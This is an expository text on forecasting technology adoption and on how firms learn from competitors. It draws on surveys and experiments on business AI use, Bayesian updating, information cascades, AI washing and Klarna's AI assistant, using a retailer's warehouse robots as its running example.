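The test involved some hindsight, because Wagenvoort and colleagues chose *β* using the complete records of all 120 technologies, which nobody could have had at the time. Actual forecast errors were also larger than the model implied, so they widened the ranges to match. Leaving out any one technology barely changed the amount of widening, and a looser set of 154 technologies gave similar results. The ranges can be very wide. For solar power in 2050, the 90% range is 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year in the thesis and 18 to 290 in the working paper. For wind, which they expect to grow much less, it is 4 to 17 in both.

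Wagenvoort and colleagues suggest that their method could be applied to AI, but their evidence only partly applies. They kept only technologies that had matured, so their hindcasts cannot show how often a promising technology stalls at 10%. Their method also assumes a fixed ceiling on adoption. That is reasonable for canals, but AI systems can now do work that they could not do when the Census Bureau began asking about them, so the ceiling has probably risen. The longest run of AI figures from a consistently worded survey question covers about two years and ended in 2025.

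### Asking firms what they plan

Forecasters can estimate adoption over the next six months by asking firms what they expect to do. The Census survey includes a question about whether a firm expects to use AI within that time. Highfill and Samuels (2026) compared the answers with later use in *AI Expectations and Outcomes* and found that firms were at first too optimistic, then briefly too cautious, and recently about right. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026.

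The next forecasts were slightly low. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 20% to 23% of the firms it surveyed from December 2025 to early May 2026 expected to be using AI within six months. Six months after those dates, actual use was about 21% to 25%. If adoption has a ceiling near 40%, firms' plans should soon level off, so a planner can use these answers to choose between curves sooner, though they give no direct information about 2031.

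### Having a tool and using it

From September 2023 the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in "producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% to about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about "any of its business functions" instead, and the share jumped to about 18%. A company that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could now answer yes. A Census economist told Ramp that the change meant losing the ability to track growth since 2023 (*The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*). A forecaster who joined the two series could mistake the change of wording for a surge in adoption.

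In October 2026, after a presidential order, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence or SI" and added that this was formerly called AI. In the first results after the change, the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, and the share answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* notes that nobody has established whether the new name caused these changes.

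Other surveys give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census result with a survey of individuals and another of senior business leaders. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) weights the Census answers by number of employees. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveys nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

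| Measure, around the end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any business function (Census) | about 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment (Bonney and colleagues) | 32% |
| US individuals using generative AI for work (Allen) | about 41% |
| Firms in four countries actively using AI (Yotzov and colleagues) | 69% |
| US firms, from senior leaders' answers, weighted by employment (TechInformed) | 78% |

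Part of the gap comes from firm size. According to TechInformed, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but provide only 26.6% of the jobs, and large firms adopt earlier. But weighting the Census answers by employment raises the figure only from 18% to 32%, so size alone cannot explain a figure of 78%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes most of the disagreement between surveys to measurement, including question wording.

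None of these shares measures how much firms use AI. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives use it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and that nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses, in which 86% of owners used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. In the survey of finance chiefs behind the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*, the typical company has revenue of $46 million and expects to invest $35,000 in AI in 2026, less than 0.1% of its revenue. The average investment is $8.3 million because a few very large firms spend heavily.

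### Decades or years?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, they expect firms to adopt AI only as fast as they can gather evidence that it is safe. They note that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

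The main precedent for slow adoption is factory electrification, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not pass half until around 1920. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, so owners built factories with several storeys and put machines close to the shafts. Replacing the engine with one big electric motor saved little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and the owner could arrange the machines across a single-storey building in the order the work was done. Few owners would pull down a sound factory to do this, so the gains came as old buildings wore out and were replaced.

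People who expect AI to spread faster reply that it needs no new buildings, because firms can use it on computers they already own. They usually cite the rapid early growth of ChatGPT, which had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, according to OpenAI. Diffusion also seems to be speeding up in general. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) studied 31 technologies in 139 countries and found that the delay before a country takes up a new technology fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. Some of that fall could be an artefact, because the data cannot yet show a 50-year delay for a technology from 2005.

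The number of firms with AI supports the faster view. Assuming a ceiling of 100%, the Census curve goes from 10% to 90% in about nine years, compared with the 12 years that cars took to replace horses. The way firms use AI supports Narayanan and Kapoor so far, though use may be deepening too. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that weekly requests per business user rose 1.4-fold overall and 3.5-fold for its most capable models between April and November 2026. These are a seller's figures about its own customers, and more requests do not necessarily mean that firms have changed how they work. No data series on depth of use is long enough yet to fit a curve.

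Putting robots in the retailer's warehouse is more like the change in David's factories than like the adoption of ChatGPT. Office staff can start using a chatbot this week, but robots need floors, shelves and goods arranged for them, and most owners will wait until a building is due for replacement. Past technologies that had to replace physical equipment spread at very different speeds. In Wagenvoort's review, a new type of steel furnace took 10.5 years to go from 10% to 90% of its market, while synthetic fibres took 58 years. If 5% of comparable warehouses now use picking robots and all of them eventually will, a logistic curve gives about 60% adoption in eight years at the furnaces' speed and about 9% at the fibres' speed.

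## What can a firm learn from its competitors' adoption?

Adoption curves suggest that picking robots could be in anywhere from 9% to 60% of comparable warehouses by 2034, a range so wide that it is little help to the retailer in planning. Its managers can instead look at what other retailers are buying. This is *competitor monitoring*, which means tracking rivals' use of a technology to anticipate change and decide when to adopt it. Managers don't have to estimate a growth rate or ceiling, and the evidence comes from firms in the same business that have risked their own money. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Competing in the Dark* argues that firms should use what they know about rivals' adoption directly in their investment decisions.

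### What firms watch

Executives pick up much of this information informally. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that information passes between firms through board members and business owners who know each other. Large firms also employ people to follow rivals, and trade associations, consultants and statistical offices publish surveys. The table shows how the retailer might use the main sources. The lead times are my rough guesses.

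| Source | What the retailer might see | How early | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcements | A rival plans robots at 15 sites | Months to two years | Firms publicise plans that later fail |
| Job advertisements | A rival wants robot technicians for a new warehouse | Up to a year | The job may be for a trial |
| Staff skills | Engineers from a robot maker have joined a rival | A year or two | Skills do not show what the rival will build |
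| Patents | A rival has patented a gripper | Several years | Many patented devices never reach a warehouse |
| Purchases | A rival has ordered robots or applied to alter a building | A year or two | Records are hard to obtain |
| Industry surveys | The share of retailers that use robots or plan to | None for use, up to two years for plans | Averages hide differences between firms |

Cullen and colleagues point out that firms have reasons both to advertise their technology and to hide it. A company that wants to impress investors will talk about its robots, but one that expects the robots to give it an advantage may keep quiet. The retailer will therefore see a distorted sample unless it combines several sources.

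### Learning and competition

A rival's adoption of a technology can change a firm's decision in two ways. Through the *learning channel*, the firm can infer something about the technology's value, because the rival may have run trials or seen results that the firm has not. Through the *competition channel*, the rival's adoption threatens the firm's position, regardless of what the firm learns about the technology.

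Suppose robots would cost the retailer $2 million and save it $1.5 million over their working life, so it does not buy them. Then its rivals install the same robots and cut their prices. If buying robots would now also prevent a $1 million loss of profit, they are worth $2.5 million to the retailer. It should buy them, even though its estimate of the savings has not changed.

A firm that wants to learn from a rival's adoption needs to know why the rival adopted. If the firm is worried about competition, how many rivals have adopted and when matters more, because even a rival that bought robots for a bad reason may cut its prices for a while.

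### What one rival's decision is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a firm can learn. Suppose the retailer gives even odds that a picking robot would pay in its own warehouse. It thinks that a similar rival would adopt the robot with probability 0.7 if it pays and 0.4 if it does not, since firms make mistakes. If the rival adopts,

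chance that it pays = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.35 / 0.55 ≈ 64%

If the rival merely copied another firm, it would have been equally likely to adopt whether or not the robot pays, so the retailer's estimate stays at 50%.

The result depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, here 0.7 to 0.4. The next table applies the same formula to other news, always starting from even odds. The probabilities are illustrative.

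| What the retailer learns | Probability if the tool pays the retailer | Probability if it does not | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A similar rival buys robots | 0.7 | 0.4 | 64% |
| A similar rival studies robots and declines | 0.3 | 0.6 | 33% |
| Amazon buys robots | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% |
| A similar rival tries a cheap chatbot | 0.6 | 0.5 | 55% |

For a small retailer, Amazon's decision to use robots is weaker evidence than a similar rival's, because robots could be profitable at Amazon's order volume and still lose money for the retailer. A rival's chatbot trial is weak evidence because chatbots cost so little to try that firms will try one that turns out to be useless. Robots are a bigger commitment. Cullen and colleagues asked Italian firms what share of their 2024 investment went to AI and robots. The median was 15.5% among firms that used robots extensively and 4% among those that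 used AI extensively.

A rival's lack of robots is little evidence against buying them until the rival has had time to decide. Early on, perhaps 7% of similar firms would have a robot if robots were profitable, and 4% if they were not. Seeing one firm adopt still raises the estimated chance that robots are profitable from 50% to 64%, but seeing one without robots lowers it only to 49%.

The number of adopters matters too. Suppose ten similar rivals decided independently, with the probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4. If five adopted, the retailer's estimate falls to 34%, because seven adopters would be typical if the robot pays. The estimate rises to 64% if six adopted and to 86% if seven did. Real rivals read the same news and talk to the same salespeople, so their decisions are not independent and the estimate should move less than this. But a firm that miscounts the adopters by one or two can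 still draw the wrong conclusion.

### How badly firms misjudge their rivals

Most firms underestimate how many of their competitors use AI or robots. Cullen and colleagues added questions to the Bank of Italy's annual business survey in spring 2025, and about 3,080 firms with at least 20 employees answered. Each firm estimated what share of similar-sized companies in its sector, its potential competitors, were using AI or robots. Half the firms, chosen at random, then received the share that the researchers had calculated from the previous year's survey. Among the firms that received no figure, the average guess was 24.6 percentage points too low, and 93% guessed at least 2.5 points too low.

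*Innovation without Borders?* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment, run at the end of 2025 in a survey by the European Central Bank and the European Commission. The analysis covers 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries. On average, firms underestimated the share of similar companies that had invested in AI by 14 percentage points in their own country and by 7 points in Germany, France and Italy, the EU's three largest economies.

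Accounts of this survey differ on the size of the error. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports that about 80% of firms guessed too low and that the average gap was about 18 points. Baumann and colleagues put the gap above 20 points in a plain-language summary for the European Central Bank's edition of their paper. The figure of 14 fits the rest of the paper best, because firms guessed about 16% on average when the true average was about 28%.

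Firms also had little idea of how their country compared with others. The share of firms that had invested in AI ranged from 20% in Greece to 48% in Austria, but firms' average guesses about their domestic competitors ranged only from about 12% to 22%. Six of the twelve countries were above the combined average of 25% for Germany, France and Italy, yet firms in all twelve believed their own country was behind those three.

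One reason for these errors is that adoption has been rising too fast for firms to keep track of it. In the Bank of Italy's surveys, the share of firms using AI rose by about two points a year between 2020 and 2024, and then by 14 points in one year. Cyprus Mail reports that large firms' estimates were less accurate than small firms', perhaps because large firms see themselves as market leaders, and that firms in digital sectors made more accurate estimates.

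However, the "true" figures are uncertain. Surveys put the share of Italian firms using AI in 2025 at about 8%, 28% or 51%, and the share that had invested in it at 19%. They covered firms of different sizes and asked different questions. A guess of 20% would be far too high by one measure and far too low by another. In the Italian experiment, the figure given to firms also counted those that in 2024 planned to adopt AI by the end of that year. Some may not have done so, which would make the error in firms' guesses look larger than it was.

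The firms' own answers show more directly that they misjudge each other. In the Italian group that received no information, 52% of firms planned to use generative AI (which produces text or images) by 2027, yet the average firm expected only 19% of its rivals to be using any AI or robots by then. These answers are hard to reconcile unless a large share of firms don't carry out their plans. A manager with no data on rivals would do better to assume that their plans resemble his own.

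### What firms do when they learn the truth

In both experiments, the firms given the figures raised their expectations of rivals' adoption, but cautiously. The Italian firms moved about a quarter of the way from their own guess towards the Bank of Italy's figure, so a firm that had guessed 20% and read 40% would move to about 25%. Firms in the EU experiment moved about a third of the way. Some caution was reasonable because Baumann and colleagues calculated separate figures for 96 combinations of country, sector and size, the smallest of which contained only three firms.

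The figures also changed some of the firms' own plans:

| Experiment | Plan | Without information | With information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Use robots by 2027 | 37.6% of firms | 44.3% of firms |
| Italy | Use predictive AI by 2027 | 48.1% of firms | 50.2% of firms |
| Italy | Use generative AI by 2027 | 52.2% of firms | 52.0% of firms |
| Twelve EU countries | Spend on AI in the next 12 months | 8.33% of investment | 10.13% of investment |

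Predictive AI estimates, for example, demand or the risk of a breakdown. Neither Italian result for AI differs significantly from zero, but the results for robots and for AI investment in the EU do.

If the information had no effect, a rise in Italian robot plans at least as large as the 6.7 points observed would have a 2.9% probability. That is not overwhelming evidence, because the researchers tested three technologies. Better evidence comes from the size of each firm's mistake. Firms whose guesses were probably furthest below the truth raised their robot plans by 11.2 points, compared with 3.4 for the others, though that difference is imprecise. Using all the firms, Cullen and colleagues estimate that each extra point in the share of rivals a firm expects to adopt AI or robots raises its own chance of planning to use robots by 0.70 points.

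In the EU experiment, every informed firm received figures for both its own country and the three large economies. Baumann and colleagues could separate the effects of the two sets of figures because firms had made different mistakes about each. Some firms' estimates were far too low for home rivals but nearly right for foreign ones. The researchers compared informed firms with uninformed firms that had made the same mistakes. When a firm's expected share of home rivals investing in AI rose by one percentage point, it planned to devote another 0.57 points of its investment to AI. Changes in beliefs about foreign firms had no significant effect.

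Both channels could explain why only home rivals mattered. A firm competes more closely with companies in its own country, and may also learn more from them because they face similar laws, customers and workers. Researchers tried to separate the channels by comparing markets. If fear of rivals drives the response, the response should be weakest where a few firms dominate, because they face less competition. In the EU study it was about half as strong in the more concentrated markets, but in Italy it was slightly stronger there. Neither difference is estimated precisely enough to rely on, so we cannot tell how much of the response is learning and how much is fear.

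A German experiment gives some evidence of both competition and learning. Menkhoff (2024) registered a plan in *Firms' AI Adoption* to divide about 6,000 firms into three groups in June 2024. One group would receive no information, another would read about studies in which generative AI raised productivity, and the third would learn how many firms in its industry used AI. *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) reports the results. Firms that already used AI cut their prices when they learned about their competitors' adoption, which looks like a response to competition, because learning that a tool works is no reason in itself to charge less. Firms that did not yet use AI became more optimistic about their own business, which looks more like learning, since a company that felt threatened would become more pessimistic.

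Menkhoff also followed the firms for a year. The information made them expect more from AI, and where the survey respondent had a lot of say in decisions, the firm was more likely to be using AI a year later. The Italian and EU experiments have so far measured only plans, which firms may abandon when they see the cost. According to *An Experiment on AI Adoption*, the registration document for the Italian study, the researchers intend to ask some of the firms a year later what they did.

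### Why the results for AI differ

Giving firms correct figures on their rivals' adoption raised planned spending on AI across the EU but did not noticeably change Italian firms' plans to use it. Cullen and colleagues suggest that about half the Italian firms already planned to use AI, which left fewer to persuade. They also suggest that a rival's use of AI means less than its use of robots, because most AI use is still experimental. But their estimates are too imprecise to rule out increases of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 for generative AI, not far from the 6.7-point increase for robots.

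I think the two experiments' results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different things. The Italian firms said whether they would use AI, and the EU firms said how much of their investment would go to it. Baumann and colleagues also tested whether the information made firms more likely to invest in AI at all. The effect was positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, much like the Italian result, and 78% of the uninformed firms already planned to invest something. Learning about rivals may therefore do little to persuade firms to start using AI but lead firms already using it to spend more.

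The Italian and EU firms also received different information. The Italian firms saw one figure for AI and robots combined, which a manufacturer could easily have assumed was mostly robots. The EU firms learned how many rivals had invested in AI. Investment is a stronger signal than use, since 70% of the EU firms used AI at least occasionally, but only about 28% of similar firms had invested in it.

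Timing may also have mattered. The Harvard Business School AI Institute expects that once AI has a track record, firms will respond to rivals' AI as strongly as they now respond to rivals' robots. The EU experiment took place more than six months after the Italian one and did find a response, but it also differed in its question, information and countries. Researchers would need to ask the same firms both questions more than once to find out whether timing made the difference.

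### How far ahead competitors can show

These experiments show that firms react to rivals' adoption, but none tested whether that adoption is a good forecast. A proper test would record what firms expected and compare it with what happened, as Farmer and Lafond did with prices.

In the Italian survey, firms that received the correct figures expected on average that 27% of their rivals would use AI or robots by 2027. But about 28% of the surveyed firms were already using AI in spring 2025, without counting robots. This rough comparison suggests that unless some firms stop using AI, the 27% forecast will be too low, and the 19% forecast by firms that did not receive the figures will be much further off. Accurate information about rivals improved the forecasts, but the firms did not trust it enough.

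Competitor monitoring should work best for forecasts a year or two ahead, because it picks up decisions that rivals have made but not yet carried out. A rival that has ordered robots and advertised for technicians will probably open a robot warehouse. Plans can also reveal a change that current use does not. *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Ropele and Tagliabracci, 2026) reports that in 2024 only 11% of Italian firms with at least 50 employees used AI, but 28% planned to within two years. By spring 2025, 28% of firms with at least 20 employees were using it. The two surveys cover firms of different sizes, so the match is partly luck, but extending the earlier growth of about two points a year would have given a forecast of only about 16%.

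When a firm looks at adoption figures, the sector matters as much as the date. In 2025 about 23% of Italian firms used robots, but the share was 46% in metals and engineering and 5% in transport, storage and communication. A warehouse firm that relied on the national average would greatly overestimate how many of its rivals use robots.

A firm can look further ahead if some other group reliably adopts earlier. Suppose Danish retailers had robots in 10% of their warehouses in 2021 and 30% in 2026, while retailers in the firm's country reached 10% in 2024. The lag is three years, so the Danish figures suggest 30% at home in about 2029. Comparing the lag at several levels of adoption shows whether it is growing or shrinking. Fink and colleagues found that delays between countries were getting shorter. If they still are, a lag from the past will give a date that is too late.

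Small firms can watch large ones in the same way, since large firms are well ahead in using AI. Watching them helps a small firm only if it will eventually do what large firms do now. Alabama's farmers could not simply adopt the hybrid corn that Iowa's farmers grew, because they needed different seed.

Comparing countries raises the same question of whether the leader is ahead of the follower or simply different. *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, by Aldasoro, Pal and colleagues, uses the adoption rates of similar American firms to predict adoption by firms in the EU. The method depends on a link between the two, which is encouraging, but it does not show how many years ahead the American firms are. *Mind the Gap*, a study of surveys from 2025 and 2026, attributes an important share of the difference in AI adoption between the United States and Europe to the kinds of workers and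 firms they have. Adoption also depends on how firms manage their staff. A European firm should therefore compare itself with American firms of its own type, and should not expect the remaining gap to close on a fixed schedule.

Firms also need to check which countries are leading. Firms in the EU experiment assumed that Germany, France and Italy were ahead, but Austria had invested most widely in AI. They planned their spending around home rivals, which makes sense if they worry about losing customers next year. A Greek retailer making a forecast for 2031 might learn more from firms in Austria.

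The retailer can watch only its rivals' plans for 2034, and those plans are forecasts too. Amazon's managers know more about warehouse robots than the retailer does, and Amazon can spend far more to make a plan come true. But its managers can't know what the robots of 2034 will be like either, and they dropped Blue Jay within months of presenting it.

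## When does watching competitors mislead?

A retailer that had copied Blue Jay would have learned quickly that Amazon had dropped it. Other mistakes are harder to notice, because accurate information about rivals can still mislead a planner.

### Technology that no rival has yet

Watching competitors reveals a technology only after one of them has decided to buy it. Suppose a robot that can reliably pick groceries goes on sale in 2030, the fourth year of a retailer's plan. A rival orders it in 2031 and opens a new warehouse in 2033. Until 2031, the retailer's notes on its competitors would correctly show no such robot, so they would not help it predict the 2033 opening.

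The harm from this delay depends on how fast the retailer can respond. If it hears about the order at once and also needs two years, its robot warehouse opens in 2033 too. If it hears only when the rival's warehouse opens, it is two years behind. If it has just put up a building for human pickers that would take five years to replace, it is three years behind even if it hears about the order at once. Watching rivals is therefore safer for purchases that a firm can make quickly, such as software subscriptions, than for buildings.

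A competitor may also come from outside the industry. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, announced in 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. According to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), shares in Teleperformance, which runs call centres for other companies, then fell sharply. Teleperformance could have monitored every other call-centre operator and still not anticipated this, because Klarna is the kind of company that buys call-centre services.

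Software vendors face the same threat from their customers. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) found that about 32% of respondents at organisations that use AI had decided against buying a software product because AI coding tools let them build it themselves. Among those in technology companies, the share was 41%. A vendor that watches only other vendors would not see these lost sales.

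A firm can respond by watching more widely, including robot makers, start-ups and its own customers. This helps it spot new entrants, but not capabilities that nobody has yet. To anticipate those, the firm needs some forecast of the technology itself.

### When firms copy each other

Rivals' decisions can also contain much less information than they appear to. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how sensible firms can all make the same mistake through an *information cascade*, in which each firm copies earlier ones and ignores its own evidence.

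Suppose picking robots would be profitable either for every retailer or for none, and the retailers initially think the two equally likely. Each retailer runs a private trial, which gives the right answer 60% of the time. The retailers then decide one after another whether to adopt the robots. Each sees the earlier decisions but not the earlier trial results, and tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

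Say the robots really do pay. The first retailer follows its trial, so it buys with probability 0.6. If it buys and the second retailer's trial also goes well, the second buys too. If the second retailer's trial goes badly, the two trials cancel out and it tosses a coin. The chances after two decisions are

both buy: 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × ½) = 0.48

both decline: 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × ½) = 0.28

one buys and one declines: 0.24

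If the first two retailers both bought, a third whose own trial went badly still puts the chance that robots pay off at 53%, so it buys. It would also have bought after a good trial, so later retailers learn nothing about its trial from its decision. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is every retailer after it. If the first two both declined, all later retailers decline for the same reason. If the first two disagreed, their decisions cancel out and the third decides as if it were the first.

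The retailers therefore all end up wrong with probability 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.48), or about 37%. If a hundred retailers had instead published their trial results and followed the majority, they would have been wrong only about 2% of the time, or nearly 3% counting ties as mistakes. Even when each trial is right 80% of the time, the cascade is still wrong in about 14% of cases. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten decisions is below 0.1%.

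The number of adopters is therefore almost meaningless to an outside observer. After two purchases in a row, the chance that robots pay off is 63%, and it is still 63% after fifty because the other 48 purchases added no information. A planner who mistook just twenty of those purchases for independent trials would put the chance above 99.9%.

A cascade can also collapse suddenly. Suppose all the retailers are buying when one bad result is published, no more reliable than any retailer's own trial. The chance that robots pay off falls from 63% to 53%, and a retailer whose own trial went badly now puts it at 43% and doesn't buy. An industry where a hundred firms had robots would look settled, but a single report could still change what the next firm does. A forecaster who extends the adoption curve is assuming that adoption is more stable than this.

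The 37% comes from a simplified model, so it does not estimate how often real industries go wrong. Real retailers differ in size and wages, can wait, and sometimes learn how a rival's robots performed. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a cascade breaks easily if some firms have better information than others or if public information arrives later. A large retailer with an excellent trial would act on its own results even if its competitors had chosen differently, so its decision would be worth watching.

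Some firms buy before they have much evidence of their own. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, describes an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives in which 64% said the risk of falling behind made them invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. The survey doesn't show what share of their purchases they made this way, but even a moderate share would weaken the evidence that a rival's purchase provides. In the last section, a similar rival's purchase raised the retailer's estimate from 50% to 64%. If half of such rivals would have bought the robots whatever they knew, the same purchase would raise it only to 55%.

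Before the cascade model existed, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave a different reason for copying. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) argued that organisations facing uncertainty copy others that seem more successful or legitimate. Laws and professional training also push organisations towards the same practices. On this theory, a manager may copy a respected company partly because the choice will be easy to defend, whether or not the technology works. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a related economic model in which managers imitate each other to protect their reputations. Someone who sees only what competitors buy cannot tell which of these motives is behind it.

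### Counting twenty rivals as two

Rivals that do not copy each other can still all be wrong together if they rely on the same news and the same salespeople.

A formula shows how much this matters. Suppose *n* rivals each estimate what a robot would save, with the same typical error, and every pair of errors has correlation *ρ* (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). If the errors were unrelated, the variance of the average would be a single estimate's variance divided by *n*. With correlated errors, it is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*. The average is then only as accurate as the average of

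*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates.

| Rivals | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

With a correlation of 0.5, twenty rivals count as about two independent ones, and adding eighty more makes almost no difference. The formula applies exactly to averages of estimates and only roughly to yes-or-no purchases. The retailer has no good way to measure *ρ*, but it can ask where each rival got its information. If eight rivals bought from one supplier after visiting the same showcase warehouse, it is safer to treat them as one piece of evidence and to look harder at the rival that tested two suppliers and bought from neither.

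### What firms say about their AI

Most news about competitors comes from the competitors themselves, and some of it is untrue. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers over their claims about AI. Delphia had said that it used its clients' data to make its AI better at predicting which companies were "about to make it big". The SEC (2024) found that Delphia did not have the capabilities it had claimed between 2019 and 2023. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The companies paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 respectively, without admitting or denying the findings. Another adviser that had invested in AI in 2021 to keep up with Delphia would have been responding to a capability that Delphia did not have.

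Two cases are too few to show how common such claims are. *Caught up in the AI rat race* (Ju, 2025) looked for a general pattern by ranking listed companies against their peers on how much they discussed their past AI investment in annual reports or earnings calls, and on the share of their employees who had AI skills according to LinkedIn. A company that ranked much higher on talk than on staff was probably exaggerating, a practice known as AI washing. A company that ranked lower on talk than on staff was keeping quiet about its AI.

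Ju found almost no relationship between how much companies talked about AI and how much they invested in it. Companies whose rivals had spent more on research and development invested more in AI, but their talk about it increased even more. To check that competition was the cause, Ju used tax credits that encouraged rivals in other states to do more research, and found the same result. The effect was modest. A one-standard-deviation rise in competitive pressure widened the gap between talk and investment by about 15% of a standard deviation. The effect was stronger among both the leaders and the laggards in AI investment.

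Rivals exaggerate most when competition is intense, which is also when a firm most wants to know what they are doing. Ju's measure can make a company look as if it is exaggerating when it buys finished AI tools and uses them heavily but employs no AI specialists. However, lawsuits over AI washing were concentrated among the companies with the largest gaps, which suggests that the measure does capture some real exaggeration.

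Job advertisements are less reliable than they look for a similar reason. *AI skill herding and capital investment* (Masi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that companies could attract more capital when their advertisements asked for the same AI skills as their peers' did, but not when their staff had those skills. A company can therefore gain from an advertisement even if it never fills the post. Comparing a rival's advertisements with its staff a year later would show whether it filled the posts.

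### Klarna's assistant

OpenAI, which supplied the model for Klarna's customer service assistant, published the results of the assistant's first month. It had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and its customer satisfaction scores matched those of human agents. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected a $40 million improvement from it. Klarna was reportedly considering a stock market listing at the time, so it had a reason to impress investors. Nobody has shown that Klarna's claims were false, but anyone who planned around them could have been misled.

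The figure of 700 agents was an estimate of equivalent work. It implies that each human agent holds about 3,300 conversations a month, or roughly 150 each working day, so either many of the conversations were short or agents handle several at once. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the assistant, found that it recited the company's documents and quickly passed him to a person, so the conversations it handled may include problems it did not solve.

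In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given cost too much weight and ended up with lower quality, and that it was recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person. The change was small. Ivanova reports that Klarna had taken on two freelance agents in a pilot scheme and was still not replacing employees who left, and that a spokesperson described the company as "very much still AI-first". Many readers of Siemiatkowski's remarks would still have concluded that the AI assistant had failed, and Masi and colleagues write that Klarna replaced 700 positions and then had to rehire.

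Later in 2025, Siemiatkowski said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million (Customer Experience Dive, 2025). A company that cut its support staff after the first announcement would have moved too early, and one that gave up on AI after the second would have concluded too much from it. The published figures all come from Klarna or its supplier, and they leave out what a rival would most need to know, such as how many customers came back with the same question.

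### Use without profit

Accurate news that a rival uses a technology does not show that the rival benefits from it. The mammogram software that spread quickly in the 2000s is one example.

McKinsey's survey is the best-known evidence of this gap for AI. Tinkoff and colleagues collected 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026. Among organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% were scaling AI agents (systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own), up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share was 22% and had hardly changed. Yet only 37% of all respondents thought AI had affected their organisation's EBIT (profit before interest and taxes), compared with 39% in Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025). About 6% attributed at least 5% of EBIT to AI and called its effect significant, the same share as the year before.

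These figures do not prove that the extra use was worthless. The share of AI-using organisations scaling it in some form rose only six points, from 38% to 44%. If half of the newcomers had gained some profit, the share reporting a profit effect would have risen about three points, and two surveys of this size can differ by that much by chance. The survey also recorded only whether there was any effect, so it would miss a small gain becoming a large one. Many respondents are managers or junior staff who may not know what drives their company's profit. McKinsey also sells advice on AI, so it may be more likely to survey people interested in the subject.

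Competition can also hide a technology's benefit. Suppose five retailers each save $1 an order with robots and then cut their prices by $1 to win customers from each other. Their profits don't rise, but a sixth retailer without robots has to match their prices and earns $1 less on every order. Flat profits among competitors are therefore weak evidence that a firm can safely ignore the technology.

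Evidence about the specific work being automated is more useful. About 41% of respondents whose organisations used AI in supply chain management reported lower costs there, though mostly by 10% or less. A rival's cost per order would be even more useful to the retailer.

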